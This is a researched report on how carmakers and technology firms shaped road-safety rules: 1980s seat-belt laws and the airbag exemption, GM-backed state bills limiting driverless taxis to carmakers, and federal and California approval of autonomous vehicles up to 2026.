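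How much the industry spent is uncertain. The National Motorists Association, which opposes belt laws, puts the lobbying campaign at $100 million. An opinion piece from FEE, a free-market publisher, also attacks the laws but gives only "millions". The $100 million has no official or scholarly source, so it is best treated as an opponent's estimate. It is at least plausible, because Dole announced a $40 million-a-year education programme to encourage belt laws, with half the money coming from the private sector, and that half would total $100 million over five years. But the announcement doesn't show what was actually spent, and Albaum reports that Congress later authorised only about $7.5 million for the programme.

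Roos (2020) reports in *When New Seat Belt Laws Drew Fire* that senior executives from GM and Chrysler, including Chrysler's chief, Lee Iacocca, lobbied state legislators directly. An Illinois lawmaker said he hadn't "seen a bill this heavily lobbied in a long time". Critics also accused GM of telling states they would lose the chance to host its new Saturn factory unless they passed a belt law. GM called the accusation "absolutely ridiculous", and it remains an allegation.

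The public message was about saving lives. Two position papers from March 1987, in the Alaska Legislature (1988) file on a belt bill, addressed the suspicion that campaigners wanted to end the federal requirement. The papers' link to Traffic Safety Now is unconfirmed. They answered "No", gave the goal as "to save lives and prevent serious injuries", and called airbags a useful supplement to belts. They added that belt laws covered nearly 70% of the population, which is more than two-thirds, but did not mention that many of those laws failed the federal criteria.

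The denial is weak evidence, because a campaigner who did want the exemption would have issued the same one. The Alaska bill is better evidence for the writers. One committee version capped the fine at $15, so a law in that form could not have counted towards the exemption, and Alaska's small population would have made little difference anyway.

Opponents were sure that carmakers backed seat-belt laws to avoid airbags. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, in *GM Seat Belt Drive Merely a Smoke Screen to Kill Air Bags*, wrote that GM's chairman, Roger Smith, was privately boasting that he would win over enough states within a year, but Nader named no witness. In a 1985 debate in the Nebraska Legislature, a senator dismissed the talk of safety and said the aim was to avoid fitting the equipment. The insurers on the other side also had a financial interest, since airbags were expected to reduce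 their claims. State Farm, which had sued the government, at first refused to discount premiums for cars with airbags because it had too little claims data. A NHTSA official asked why the agency should then rely on the same thin data.

### Why the exemption failed

Supporters of automatic restraints didn't try to stop belt laws. Charles Hurley of the National Safety Council said his organisation would lobby for laws worded to show that they were not meant to overturn the federal rule. Albaum explains that in practice this meant making each law fail at least one of the criteria. The carmakers lobbied for their own versions, and most of the laws that passed were compromises.

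New Jersey set a maximum fine of $20. Illinois barred courts from reducing damages because someone had not worn a belt. New York allowed fines of up to $50 but set no minimum, and Governor Mario Cuomo added a memorandum suggesting that people could leave off an uncomfortable shoulder belt. Massachusetts would have required automatic protection in cars sold there if the federal requirement ended. California included the same provision and a clause that would have cancelled its belt law if the Department counted the law towards the exemption.

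Some supporters of low fines wanted to protect the airbag, but an analyst who did not know the federal rule would have read those fines as a concession to people who disliked belt laws. Burnley later said that he and Dole had been dismayed, because they had written the criteria to make the laws enforceable. Many laws also let police ticket a driver only after stopping them for another offence. Roos lists this among the reasons that laws failed to qualify, but the federal criteria did not forbid it.

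The Department declined to say which laws qualified. In September 1986 a federal appeals court rejected the insurers' challenge to the exemption as premature, but observed that the existing laws, which covered half the population, apparently did not meet the criteria. It added that opponents could return to court if the Department departed from those criteria. Voters in Nebraska and Massachusetts repealed their belt laws that November. Too few laws qualified by the deadline of 1 April 1989, so the requirement took effect for all 1990 cars.

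### Lives saved

TRB reports that belt use rose from 14% in 1984 to 42% in 1987, as 31 states passed belt laws. The Department of Transportation's evaluation of the first year of New York's law found that belt use there rose from 16% to 57% before declining, and estimated that the law saved about 220 lives and prevented 3,500 serious injuries. A NHTSA fact sheet in the Alaska file credits belt laws with saving 1,058 lives from December 1984 to September 1986 and estimates that they cut front-seat deaths by 7%.

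The 7% fall in deaths was smaller than the rise in belt use might suggest. If belts halve the risk of death and use rises from 14% to 45%, deaths should fall by about 17%, or by 13% if belts cut the risk by only 40%. One likely reason is that careful drivers buckled up first and the people most likely to crash did not. The 7% is also uncertain, since a comparison in the same fact sheet with states that had no belt laws gave 11% for the first half of 1986.

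Airbags did little to reduce deaths in those years because few cars had them. In 1988 NHTSA and an insurers' research group found that airbags made no real difference to insurance injury costs. Production of cars with driver airbags was expected to grow from about 480,000 in the 1989 model year to 3.3 million in 1990. NHTSA estimated that seat belts, airbags and all other vehicle safety technologies together saved 27,621 lives in 2012.

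### What the carmakers wanted

The evidence fits a campaign with two purposes. The carmakers asked the Department to drop the restraint requirement before any exemption was available, and they founded Traffic Safety Now only after Dole offered one. TRB describes the campaign as a response to that offer, although it wrongly attributes the offer to the Supreme Court. Albaum thinks the 1984 decision itself probably did more than anything else to change opinion on belt laws. The industry would probably have spent much less on belt laws if there had been no costlier rule for them to replace.

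Yet in the late 1970s an industry group had spent nearly $1 million advertising seat belts in southeast Michigan, where belt use rose by four or five percentage points. The automatic-restraint rule was already a threat by then, so the campaign doesn't prove that the industry's interest in belts was independent of it. But a carmaker could sincerely believe that belts were the better protection and also want to avoid paying for airbags, and the new laws saved lives whichever motive mattered more.

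The carmakers had different plans. In June 1986 Ford asked NHTSA to keep accepting a driver airbag with an ordinary passenger belt after the phase-in years. This would loosen the rule, and Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, believed Ford's only motive was profit. Ford argued that passenger airbags were not ready and that without the change driver airbags would disappear too. The insurers' safety institute supported Ford, and in March 1987 the Department of Transportation agreed to extend the allowance until September 1993. Ford and Chrysler then made airbags standard in many of their cars, though Chrysler's chief, Iacocca, had bitterly opposed them.

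The carmakers continued to support belt laws after the exemption expired. In 1996, after the child deaths, they joined insurers and child-seat makers in a campaign that pressed states to let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt. Stronger belt laws could no longer free the carmakers from having to install airbags, but the companies had a new commercial reason to want people belted, because their airbags were most dangerous to unbelted people.

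## General Motors and state bills on who may run driverless cars, 2016 to 2017

Whether a belt law counted towards the federal exemption depended on details such as the size of a fine. When General Motors promoted state laws on driverless cars thirty years later, the definition of a "motor vehicle manufacturer" determined who could run driverless taxis, and its wording changed from bill to bill.

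### The Michigan bill

Since 2013 Michigan had banned automated driving on public roads except for research and testing. In May 2016 state senators introduced bills to lift the ban. One of them, Senate Bill 996, set up "SAVE projects" (for "safe autonomous vehicle"), in which a carmaker could offer the public rides in driverless cars within an area it chose. GM helped draft the bill, according to Vision Systems Design's *Bill backed by GM would prohibit tech companies from testing autonomous vehicles* (2017), and similar bills elsewhere became known as SAVe Acts.

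Only a motor vehicle manufacturer could run a SAVE project. Michigan Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 995* (2016), a companion bill, defined a manufacturer as a firm that had "manufactured and distributed" motor vehicles in the United States, certified as meeting federal safety standards, and had filed its details with NHTSA. GM, Ford and Toyota already met this definition through their existing business. Google, whose driverless-car project became Waymo, and Uber did not.

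Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, wrote in Stanford CIS's *Michigan's Automated Driving Bills* (2016) that under the first draft, GM could run a network of driverless taxis and Google and Uber could not. He added that the draft did not forbid other driverless taxi services, a qualification that later press reports tended to drop. The draft expressly permitted carmakers to run them, and everyone else would have had to rely on whatever the general law allowed.

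*The SAVe Act* (Lange, Licht and colleagues, 2017), by four antitrust lawyers at WilmerHale, lists Nvidia, Microsoft and the parts maker Bosch alongside Uber as companies that the narrow definition could shut out. It also warns that a court might take "distributed" to mean sold through dealers, in which case even an experienced carmaker without dealers would fail the test. Tesla, which sells from its own stores, is the obvious example, and GM had backed a 2016 Indiana bill to stop Tesla from running its stores there, according to Fox Business. Nobody has shown that the drafters had Tesla in mind, and "distributed" may mean only "sold".

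By the time the Michigan Senate passed the bills in September 2016, the text also allowed taxi networks that used cars "supplied or controlled" by a carmaker. Google still wanted changes. On 20 September it told a House committee that it supported the bills, as did Lyft, a week after GM and Ford had done so. Michigan House Fiscal Agency's *Autonomous and Self-Driving Vehicles* (2016) records these positions, and also the new clause in the committee's version. A firm could now count as a manufacturer in a second way, if it met three conditions:

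- it had made automated vehicles in the United States that were certified to federal safety standards;
- it had driven such vehicles at least a million miles on public roads, with a test driver aboard and the system engaged;
- it had at least $10 million of insurance or an equivalent.

Vision Systems Design credits the change to both Uber and Waymo, while Lowy mentions only complaints from Waymo. The change suited Waymo much better, since Waymo had already logged more than two million miles. Uber did not make cars but was fitting its system to Volvos, so its best hope in Michigan was the clause on supplied cars.

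In September, the bills' wording could have meant that any company might run driverless taxis, that a company needed a carmaker as a partner, or that it at least had to buy a carmaker's vehicles. The governor signed the bills on 8 December 2016. Smith told Fortune (2016) that the final laws were "still a mess".

### The bills of 2017

Early in 2017 legislators introduced similar bills in Georgia, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts and Tennessee. Lowy reported that these returned to the Michigan approach without its compromise, and the trade press said much the same. This description is accurate for Tennessee and Massachusetts, where Lange and colleagues found the "distributed" wording, and Fox Business confirms that Tennessee's bill had no exception for Waymo. Georgia's House Bill 248 reserved its special rules for vehicle manufacturers that ran fleets, and Smith, writing for Stanford CIS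 (2017), thought it an open question whether other developers could operate outside those rules.

Of the other two bills, Illinois General Assembly's *Safe Autonomous Vehicle (SAVE) Act* (2017) copied Michigan's compromise, including the million-mile requirement. Maryland General Assembly's *Vehicle Laws* (2017) kept the requirements for a million miles and $10 million of cover but dropped the easier test for established carmakers, so GM would have had to meet both conditions too. Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Vehicle Laws* (2017), the official analysis for legislators, interpreted the conditions the same way. By its own account, GM started testing its self-driving Chevrolet Bolts on public roads only in June 2016, so they probably could not have covered a million miles by the following winter.

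The table shows which firms would have counted as manufacturers under each wording. Two rows list Waymo as only "probably" a manufacturer because it was installing its system in Chrysler's vehicles, and the bills did not make clear whether that counted as making a car.

| Who counts as a manufacturer | Where | GM | Waymo | Uber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm that has made and distributed certified cars | Tennessee and Massachusetts bills, 2017 | Yes | No | No |
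| The same, or a maker of automated cars with a million test miles and $10 million of cover | Michigan law, 2016; Illinois bill, February 2017 | Yes | Probably | No |
| Only a maker of automated cars with a million test miles and $10 million of cover | Maryland bill, 2017 | Not yet | Probably | No |
| Anyone who builds a fully driverless vehicle or converts one | Illinois rewrite, April 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

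The Maryland bill was also stricter than Michigan's law because it would have outlawed automated driving anywhere in the state except in a SAVE project, with fines of up to $10,000. A firm that lacked the required miles could not have accumulated them there.

Some smaller clauses are more specific than a general interest in safety would require. The Illinois bill would have barred anyone who had ever run a self-driving vehicle in any state in express violation of a permit rule. Uber had run its cars in San Francisco without a permit only weeks earlier, though it disputed that the rule applied. The clause may have come from the sponsor, Michael Zalewski, who had previously proposed regulating Uber statewide. The Illinois and Maryland bills also required each car to have an automatic crash alert and a built-in link between passengers and the manufacturer. Lange and colleagues thought the crash-alert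 rules resembled GM's OnStar service. A car with no driver needs some way to call for help, so this clause is weaker evidence of self-interest than the definition.

### Who brought the text to legislators

GM's lobbyist Harry Lightsey denied that the bills were GM's doing, and the company pointed out that lawmakers decide what to file. But Zalewski said, "General Motors approached me about it". He said the company told him of its success in Michigan and described Chicago as a big market. William Ferguson, the Maryland sponsor, also said he had acted at GM's urging. He hoped the company would expand its transmission plant near Baltimore, and said its lobbyists had told him GM would look more favourably on Maryland if the state had a legal framework. After Lowy asked GM about the plant, Ferguson clarified that the company had made no explicit promise.

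Relying on interviews with legislators, Hicks and Ponce (2018) report in *SB 219* that "a large auto manufacturer" had proposed a Georgia bill like Michigan's by the 2017 session. They do not name the manufacturer, but Lightsey spoke at a Georgia Senate hearing that February, according to WABE's *Ga. Lawmakers Consider Bills Regulating Self-Driving Cars* (2017).

Lowy also found that GM had given $2,000 to Zalewski, $2,500 to his Republican co-sponsor in the Illinois House and $3,500 to the sponsor in the state Senate. In Tennessee it had given $3,000 to the political committee of Mark Green, the Senate sponsor, and $2,000 to William Lamberth, the House sponsor, a month before Lamberth introduced his bill. Zalewski and Lamberth both denied any connection. The five gifts total $13,000, too little to be strong evidence of why anyone sponsored a bill. GM probably got more influence from its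 dealers, many of whom have close ties to local politicians, than from these gifts.

GM sought such bills elsewhere without success. Faith Winter, a Democratic representative in Colorado, said legislators there "didn't want to pick winners and losers". In Arizona, the governor's staff and lawmakers met GM, Waymo, Uber, Lyft and other companies in January 2017. Bob Worsley, the Republican who chaired the state Senate's transportation committee, said GM argued for the bill and everyone else opposed it. He called the bill "a protectionist measure for everybody in manufacturing". Lyft opposed it even though GM was one of its investors.

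### GM's reasons and the wording

GM argued publicly that one careless company could set back the whole industry. Lightsey told a Nashville newspaper that the provisions were meant to ensure that participants had "the background and the ability to protect the public safety", according to The Drive's *GM Backing Bills That Could Block Uber, Waymo from Testing Self-Driving Cars*. Gardner Web's *Pending State Laws on Self-Driving Cars Could Block Non-Carmakers* reports that GM also told Automotive News it had meant to let in established firms such as Uber and Waymo and keep out "fly-by-night" startups.

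The argument has some force. A startup with little to lose may take risks, and its competitors would bear most of the resulting loss of public trust. A large carmaker has assets and a reputation to protect, and long experience with recalls. Lamberth said he knew a manufacturer's car would have gone through "a thousand different tests" before it reached the road.

But those tests were of cars with human drivers, and the bills required no equivalent test of the driving system. Under Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled Senate Bill No. 996* (2016), a carmaker certified its own eligibility by declaring that its cars had an automated driving system, a crash alert and a data recorder, that the fleet complied with the law, and that each car could obey traffic rules. It did not have to show any test miles or results before starting, but afterward it had to keep incident records and send periodic safety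 summaries to the state and NHTSA. It could start as soon as it had notified the state. Michigan Legislature's *Automated Vehicles; Driving & Testing* (2017) explains that the state had no duty to approve the certification or monitor the service. A carmaker that had never tested a driverless car could therefore have opened a taxi service, but the original wording barred Waymo, which had driven two million miles, from doing so.

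A testing rule would have served GM's stated aim better, and GM had already described one. In March 2017, it said in *GM Watching Policies that Pave the Way for Safe Self-Driving Vehicle Testing* (2017) that it was collecting "statistically significant safety data" to prove its cars were ready before they carried passengers without a driver. A law requiring every operator to do the same would have stopped fly-by-night firms and admitted Waymo. It would also have bound GM to a plan it had already announced.

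Such a law would have been hard to write, and the million-mile condition is a crude version of it. Americans drive about 3.1 trillion miles a year, and about 35,000 people died on the roads in 2015, or roughly one death per 90 million miles. A million miles without a death therefore shows almost nothing about how deadly a car is, though it shows how often the car has minor collisions or needs its test driver to step in. Even a crude condition screens out firms with no record better than asking whether the firm makes cars.

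Accountability is a better reason for preferring carmakers. GM accepted a real burden, because a manufacturer running a SAVE project had to take on liability for any incident in which the driving system was at fault. But another firm could have accepted the same liability and insured against it, as Michigan's second route to qualifying assumed.

GM's own driverless technology also came from a startup. In March 2016, two months before the Michigan bill appeared, GM announced it would buy Cruise Automation. If Cruise had stayed independent, the original definition would have excluded it.

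GM may have treated the narrow wording as a starting point for negotiation. Green said the disputed language was there "to get people to join the discussion", and GM said in February 2017 that it was talking to Uber and Waymo about wording everyone could support. But Brad Stertz of Audi, which feared the bills would exclude its partly self-driving cars, said GM had so far refused to accept changes. The Michigan compromise already existed by then, so a company that wanted only to stop fly-by-night firms could have offered it in every state. The compromise did appear in Illinois, where the sponsor says GM approached him. Lamberth may have chosen to leave it out in Tennessee, since he consulted others besides GM and was himself wary of technology companies. The exclusion of Waymo is therefore weaker evidence about GM in 2017 than it was in Michigan the year before, when GM helped to draft the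 text.

### The coalition's interests

The Self-Driving Coalition's complaint that the bills would favour one company is somewhat more credible because its members included Ford and Volvo alongside Uber, Lyft and Waymo. Ford and Volvo made cars, so they did not need a wider definition to qualify. They still had an interest in the outcome, because Volvo's cars carried Uber's system and Ford had just invested in Argo AI, an outside developer.

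The coalition's statement against the bills did not propose a safety test to replace the manufacturer rule. Chan Lieu, one of its advisers, suggested in Venable's *Automotive News interviews Chan Lieu on SAVe Act legislation* (2017) that it might be too early for state laws without federal guidance, and Uber also thought it was early. Firms that could already test on public roads in many states stood to gain from delay, just as GM did from its definition. Reuters reported that GM was lobbying Congress at the same time to change federal rules.

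### What became of the bills and of GM's robotaxis

Committees of the Maryland General Assembly rejected both versions of the bill in March 2017. In Illinois, Zalewski filed a rewrite in April that counted anyone who converted a vehicle to full autonomy as a manufacturer (Illinois General Assembly, *Amendment to House Bill 2747*, 2017). The bill died when the session ended in January 2019. Illinois legislators have since revived the idea in a new Safe Autonomous Vehicle Act, which was in committee in February 2026 (BillTrack50, 2025). Hicks and Ponce (2017) did not list Massachusetts among the states with driverless-car laws.

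Tennessee's governor signed the state's bill as the "Automated Vehicles Act" on 6 June 2017 (Plural, 2017). The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, complained that the law still kept some innovators out, but it used the bill's earlier name, so it may have been describing a version that legislators later amended.

Georgia's legislators rejected GM's proposal and invited all sides to write a different bill. GM, Ford, Google, Apple, Uber, insurers and trial lawyers took part. The law, which the governor signed in May 2017, allowed the operator to be a carmaker, a technology company, a taxi firm or an individual owner. Operators had to carry two and a half times the usual taxi insurance until the end of 2019. But legislators had also removed mandatory data collection, advance authorisation of tests and annual reports from the bill. Once no group of firms could keep the others out,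 the companies and legislators settled on a law that was less demanding for everyone.

In October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from GM's Cruise business. The Cruise car struck her and then dragged her about twenty feet as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, partly because it found that the company had misrepresented safety information, and Cruise halted driverless service nationwide. GM stopped funding the robotaxi work in December 2024. Lightsey had warned in 2017 that one unsafe operator could do great harm to public trust, but Cruise belonged to GM, which would have met every version of the manufacturer test except, at first, Maryland's.

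## Approval of driverless cars in Washington and California, 2016 to 2026

California could take Cruise's robotaxis off the road in 2023 because the company needed state permits to run them. Federal law did not require a permit, so no federal agency could have withdrawn one. When federal officials raised the idea of approving driverless cars in advance, carmakers and technology firms opposed it.

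### Pre-market approval and the House draft of 2017

American carmakers certify that their own cars meet NHTSA's safety standards, and a 1966 law lets the agency test cars already on sale and order recalls. In 2016 the standards covered equipment such as brakes, mirrors and restraints, but none measured how well a computer drives. A firm could sell a driverless car without showing federal regulators that it drove safely, provided the car kept a steering wheel and pedals, because the standards were written for cars with them.

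In its first policy on automated vehicles, published in September 2016, the Obama administration suggested that Congress might want to introduce pre-market approval of the kind the Federal Aviation Administration gives new aircraft technology. The industry opposed the suggestion, according to a June 2017 Reuters report reprinted by Carrier Management.

The argument for requiring approval in advance is that a recall comes only after a defect appears on the road, where other people bear the risk. One argument against it is that many people die in cars driven by humans, so a slow review of a safer technology also leads to deaths. Driving software also changes far more often than aircraft do, and an agency that had to approve each version could delay fixes as well as faulty updates.

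The Reuters report described a House Republican draft of 14 bills that would have favoured the industry by barring states from setting their own rules on the design and testing of self-driving cars and barring federal regulators from demanding pre-market approval. States would have kept insurance and registration rules, but could not have used them to regulate the technology. Until NHTSA wrote a standard for automated driving, the draft would have blocked state design and testing rules with no federal standard to replace them.

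Reuters called the draft a victory for GM, Alphabet and Tesla, among others. That spring, GM and Alphabet's Waymo took opposite sides on the state bills that limited driverless taxis to carmakers. Although their interests differed on who could enter the market, both companies had an interest in avoiding approval. Mitch Bainwol, who headed the main carmakers' association, told Congress to remove state laws that could "unduly burden or restrict" self-driving vehicles.

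Two smaller clauses served narrower interests. One would have let the Transportation Department exempt up to 100,000 vehicles a year from federal safety standards, up from 2,500 under existing law. This exemption matters to firms that want to build cars without steering wheels or pedals, but firms that fit their systems to ordinary cars, as Waymo did with Chrysler's minivans, don't need it. The other clause would have classed the crash data and test reports firms gave regulators as confidential business information. That secrecy would need a separate argument about trade secrets, because the case for uniform national rules can justify overriding the states but not withholding data.

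The House passed a self-driving car bill by voice vote in 2017, but it stalled. Bloomberg Government's *Self-Driving Car Rules Get Renewed Push as Congress Eyes China* attributes the failure of such bills to unions, trial lawyers and safety concerns. In 2023 an industry association whose members included Waymo, Cruise, Ford and Uber pressed Congress to try again. More than 20 safety and consumer groups wrote to oppose any bill that allowed exemptions from safety standards or preempted state laws. One of the critics was Joan Claybrook, the former head of NHTSA who had doubted Ford's motives over airbags in 1986.

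### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026

In 2023, two members of the House offered rival draft bills. Bob Latta, a Republican, wanted standards that would speed up deployment. Debbie Dingell, a Democrat, wanted more safety data, and her draft would have made the manufacturer the legal driver under traffic laws. The Transport Workers Union preferred Dingell's draft. In January 2026 the two released a joint draft, the SELF DRIVE Act, which the law firm Sidley Austin analysed in *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*.

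The draft would require every maker of an automated driving system to write a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. It would have to explain, among other things, how the car detects pedestrians and emergency vehicles and how it comes to a safe stop. NHTSA would have to issue the standard by 30 September 2027. But each maker would certify its own safety case and give it to the government only if asked. Firms in the industry already use safety cases, so the requirement would add little burden for established ones.

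Sidley doubts that regulators could enforce the standard against a weak safety case. The 1966 law requires federal standards to use objective terms, but the draft relies on words such as "appropriately" and "relevant". The draft would let NHTSA specify which topics a safety case must cover, but would not require it to set a level of performance. If NHTSA found a firm's argument unconvincing, the firm could reply that it had covered every topic.

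The preemption clause depends on the same document. No state could prohibit, "in whole or in part", the manufacture, sale or introduction into interstate commerce of an automated vehicle whose maker "develops a safety case". A firm would gain protection from state bans by completing paperwork that it certifies itself. Sidley expects the clause to override much of what states have done, but notes that it covers making and selling vehicles and may leave states free to regulate cars already in use, for example by revoking an operating licence. The distinction matters a great deal to robotaxi firms, which operate their cars instead of selling them. A court could decide that California can still require permits, or that refusing a permit unlawfully keeps the car out of commerce.

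The draft would also require firms to report serious crashes to a national repository and, for at least five years, to report each quarter how many miles their systems had driven. States could use the repository but could not demand the same crash reports themselves. The draft would keep the existing cap of 2,500 exemptions, although a separate draft by the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, would raise it to 90,000.

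The repository resembles Dingell's 2023 proposal, and industry groups had sought the preemption clause and larger exemptions since 2017. These similarities suggest which side favored each clause, but not which company asked for which wording. The bill became H.R. 7390, and CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* still described it as proposed legislation after California adopted new rules at the end of April 2026. Its progress since then is unclear. In July the Trump administration was working on its own safety requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

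### California's permits

California divides approval of driverless cars between two agencies, according to *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed ruling by the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). A firm must first apply to the state's motor-vehicle department, which issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment. A firm that wants to carry passengers must then apply to the CPUC, which has long licensed limousines and other hired cars.

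The commission runs pilot and deployment programmes, both of which have versions with and without a driver. Only the deployment programmes let a firm charge fares for rides in autonomous vehicles. The commission itself votes on applications for driverless deployment. If the motor-vehicle department suspends a firm's permit, the commission's authorisation lapses automatically. In August 2023 the commission approved driverless service by Waymo and Cruise, and Waymo's approval survived a legal challenge.

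Even a firm that already holds permits can wait more than six months for approval of a new request. Waymo filed a request with the commission on 28 January 2026, added to it in May, and got approval on 14 August (CPUC, 2026). Electrek (2026), an electric-vehicle news site that often criticises Tesla, reported that the approval covered driving by day and night in rain, fog and hail, and applied to Waymo's new Ojai vehicle as well as its Jaguars.

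On 28 April 2026, California's motor-vehicle department lifted a ban on driverless vehicles over 10,001 pounds, which opened the state to driverless freight. It also tightened oversight of all classes of driverless vehicle (Insurance Journal, 2026).

### Uber in San Francisco and Tempe

Uber was the first prominent firm to refuse a California permit. On 14 December 2016 it began offering rides in San Francisco in Volvos fitted with its self-driving system, each with an employee at the wheel. California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered it to stop until it had a testing permit. The fee can't have been the obstacle, since the permit cost $150 and about twenty firms held one. But permit holders did have to report crashes and, each year, how often their drivers had to take over from the system.

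Uber argued that it needed no permit because California law defined an autonomous vehicle as one that could drive without a person controlling or monitoring it, and its cars, it said, could not. Anthony Levandowski, who ran the programme, complained that Tesla needed no permit for Autopilot. The comparison had some force, since both systems needed a person to watch the road, but Uber was developing a car that would eventually drive alone, and the permit existed for testing such cars.

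On 21 December the department revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars. Uber moved them to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey publicly welcomed them and the state required no special permit. Uber soon applied for a testing permit in California and received it in March 2017.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but that the system never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. The board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety management and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended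 Uber's testing in the state eight days after the crash.

The death does not prove that Uber should have stayed under California's rules. California's testing permit also relied on a human to catch the system's mistakes, and Uber already held that permit by then. The permit would have given regulators a record of how often drivers had to take over and the power to suspend testing, but it would not have required Uber to show that its system could recognise a person pushing a bicycle.

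### What Waymo and Tesla asked for

In August 2025 the utilities commission opened a new proceeding on driverless passenger services, and Waymo and Tesla both filed comments in January 2026. Waymo told the commission that it held all the commission's authorisations and was giving more than 450,000 paid driverless rides a week in four states. Tesla (2026) acknowledged that it did not have the permits to run autonomous rides in California. Its cars there carried a human driver who used Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system.

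Engineers call such a system Level 2. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but the person in the driver's seat must watch the road throughout and remains responsible. Waymo's system is Level 4, which means it needs no driver in the places and conditions it was designed for. California law does not count a Level 2 car as an autonomous vehicle, so Tesla needed only the ordinary permit for hired cars.

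If firms treat permits as a way to hold back competitors, we would expect the firm with a permit to defend it and the firm without one to call it a barrier. The filings partly support this. The table compares the two firms' requests on the points where both took a position.

| Issue | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on Level 2 rides | Every quarter, as for autonomous services | No new reports |
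| Reports on driverless rides | Once a year for established operators | The same reports for privately owned cars as for company fleets |
| Calling a Level 2 service "robotaxi" or "self-driving" | Forbid it | No new rule |
| Telling riders about Level 2 | Notice and consent before any trip | Notice, but no consent for each ride |
| Publishing where and when pilot services may drive | Not needed | Not needed |
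| Driverless rides for minors | Allow them, with each firm setting the minimum age | Allow them for older minors, with a mandatory minimum age |

All of Waymo's requests on Level 2 would have burdened Tesla but not Waymo. Waymo ran no Level 2 service, and the commission already required firms in its autonomous programmes to have a plan for rider notice and consent. Tesla opposed per-ride consent, arguing that the driver, not the passenger, decides when a Level 2 system is appropriate, and it promised to respect a rider's request for manual driving.

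But Waymo also had good reasons. A rider who thinks the car is driving itself has no reason to object when the driver looks away. Others shared the concern, including Uber, which had also asked for rules on misleading claims. According to Electrek, a judge ruled in December 2025 that Tesla's marketing of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" broke California's false-advertising law, and a senior CPUC official said in March 2026 that Tesla was "not operating an autonomous vehicle service".

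In its reply comments of November 2025, Tesla (2025) argued that existing false-advertising law already punished misleading claims and that a further rule would be redundant. The ruling a month later supports this argument, since the law did work, but the delay weakens it. Electrek's *Tesla lobbies CA to keep Robotaxi data hidden as Waymo pushes transparency* (2025) points out that the dispute had by then lasted more than four years, and that Tesla had started its "Robotaxi" service in the meantime.

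The requests on data reporting reveal more about Waymo. According to Tesla's reply, Waymo's opening comments of October 2025 proposed quarterly reports from Level 2 services. In the same comments, Waymo proposed reporting less often itself. Waymo (2026) asked for this again in January, proposing that operators with at least three years under a driverless deployment permit report once a year. The commission had authorised only Waymo and Cruise in August 2023, and Cruise had since closed, so Waymo seems to have been the only firm that would soon qualify.

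Waymo's stated reason for annual reports was that ride-hailing companies such as Uber report annually. A regulator may also learn less from each report after years of receiving them. But the comparison with Uber would support annual reports for Level 2 services too, since they have a human driver and so are closer to ordinary ride-hailing than Waymo's service is. A better argument for frequent reports was that hardly anyone outside Tesla knew how its system performed in paid service. Tesla called the reports voluminous data "of little value" and suggested that the commission instead use the crash reports NHTSA collects under a standing order. The SELF DRIVE Act would replace that order with a repository for crashes of fully automated systems, which could end the federal record Tesla relied on.

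Before a fleet first carries passengers, its operator must attest to 30 days of driving on California roads. The commission asked whether a firm should attest again when it changes its operating limits, for example by adding freeways. Waymo answered that the rule "makes sense for new entrants" but not for firms with experience. Los Angeles's transport department wanted a new attestation for changes such as adding freeways. The proposed decision of September 2026 adopted Waymo's position and almost the same reasoning.

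In its opening comments, Tesla (2025) accepted that a driverless car should have permits from both agencies, but warned that restrictions on Level 2 services might drive investment to other markets and that publishing operating limits could discourage firms from entering California. It also wanted to let privately owned cars join a driverless fleet, as they can in 15 other states it listed, if they operated "at the direction of the manufacturer" that held the permits. This arrangement would suit a company that sells cars to the public, and it would give a carmaker control over how its customers' cars could be used for hire.

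Tesla usually supported the principle of rules on training and safety information but resisted the details. In its opening comments, Tesla urged the commission at least six times to leave a matter to the carrier's discretion. Waymo often did the same. Both companies opposed a standard for how fast customer support must answer a rider. Both closed by asking the commission to avoid "unnecessary regulatory burdens", Waymo for autonomous services and Tesla for Level 2.

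Two of Waymo's requests don't fit a simple account of rivalry. The commission already published the operating limits of driverless deployment services, which meant Waymo's. Publishing the limits of pilot services too would mainly have burdened newcomers, so a firm intent on raising its rivals' costs should have supported the change, but Waymo opposed it. Waymo also wanted the commission's staff to grant exemptions more easily, which would have helped Amazon's Zoox, whose cars have no driver's controls. On minors, it was Tesla that wanted stricter rules, with a mandatory minimum age, parental tracking and background checks. Waymo hoped to carry 14- to 17-year-olds, as it did in Phoenix, and wanted each firm to set its own age limit. Tesla had no driverless service in California, so strict rules for one would not yet have burdened it.

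Each firm therefore asked for lighter rules on the service it was running. Waymo also asked for stricter rules that only Tesla would have to follow, though not at every opportunity. The proposed decision did not address Level 2 services. It extended the publication of operating limits to driverless pilots, although both companies opposed this, and left rides for minors to a later decision. It had no legal effect until the commission voted, which could happen on 8 October at the earliest.

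### Blackouts and crash records

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. By about 5 p.m. the staff could not answer all the requests promptly, and cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

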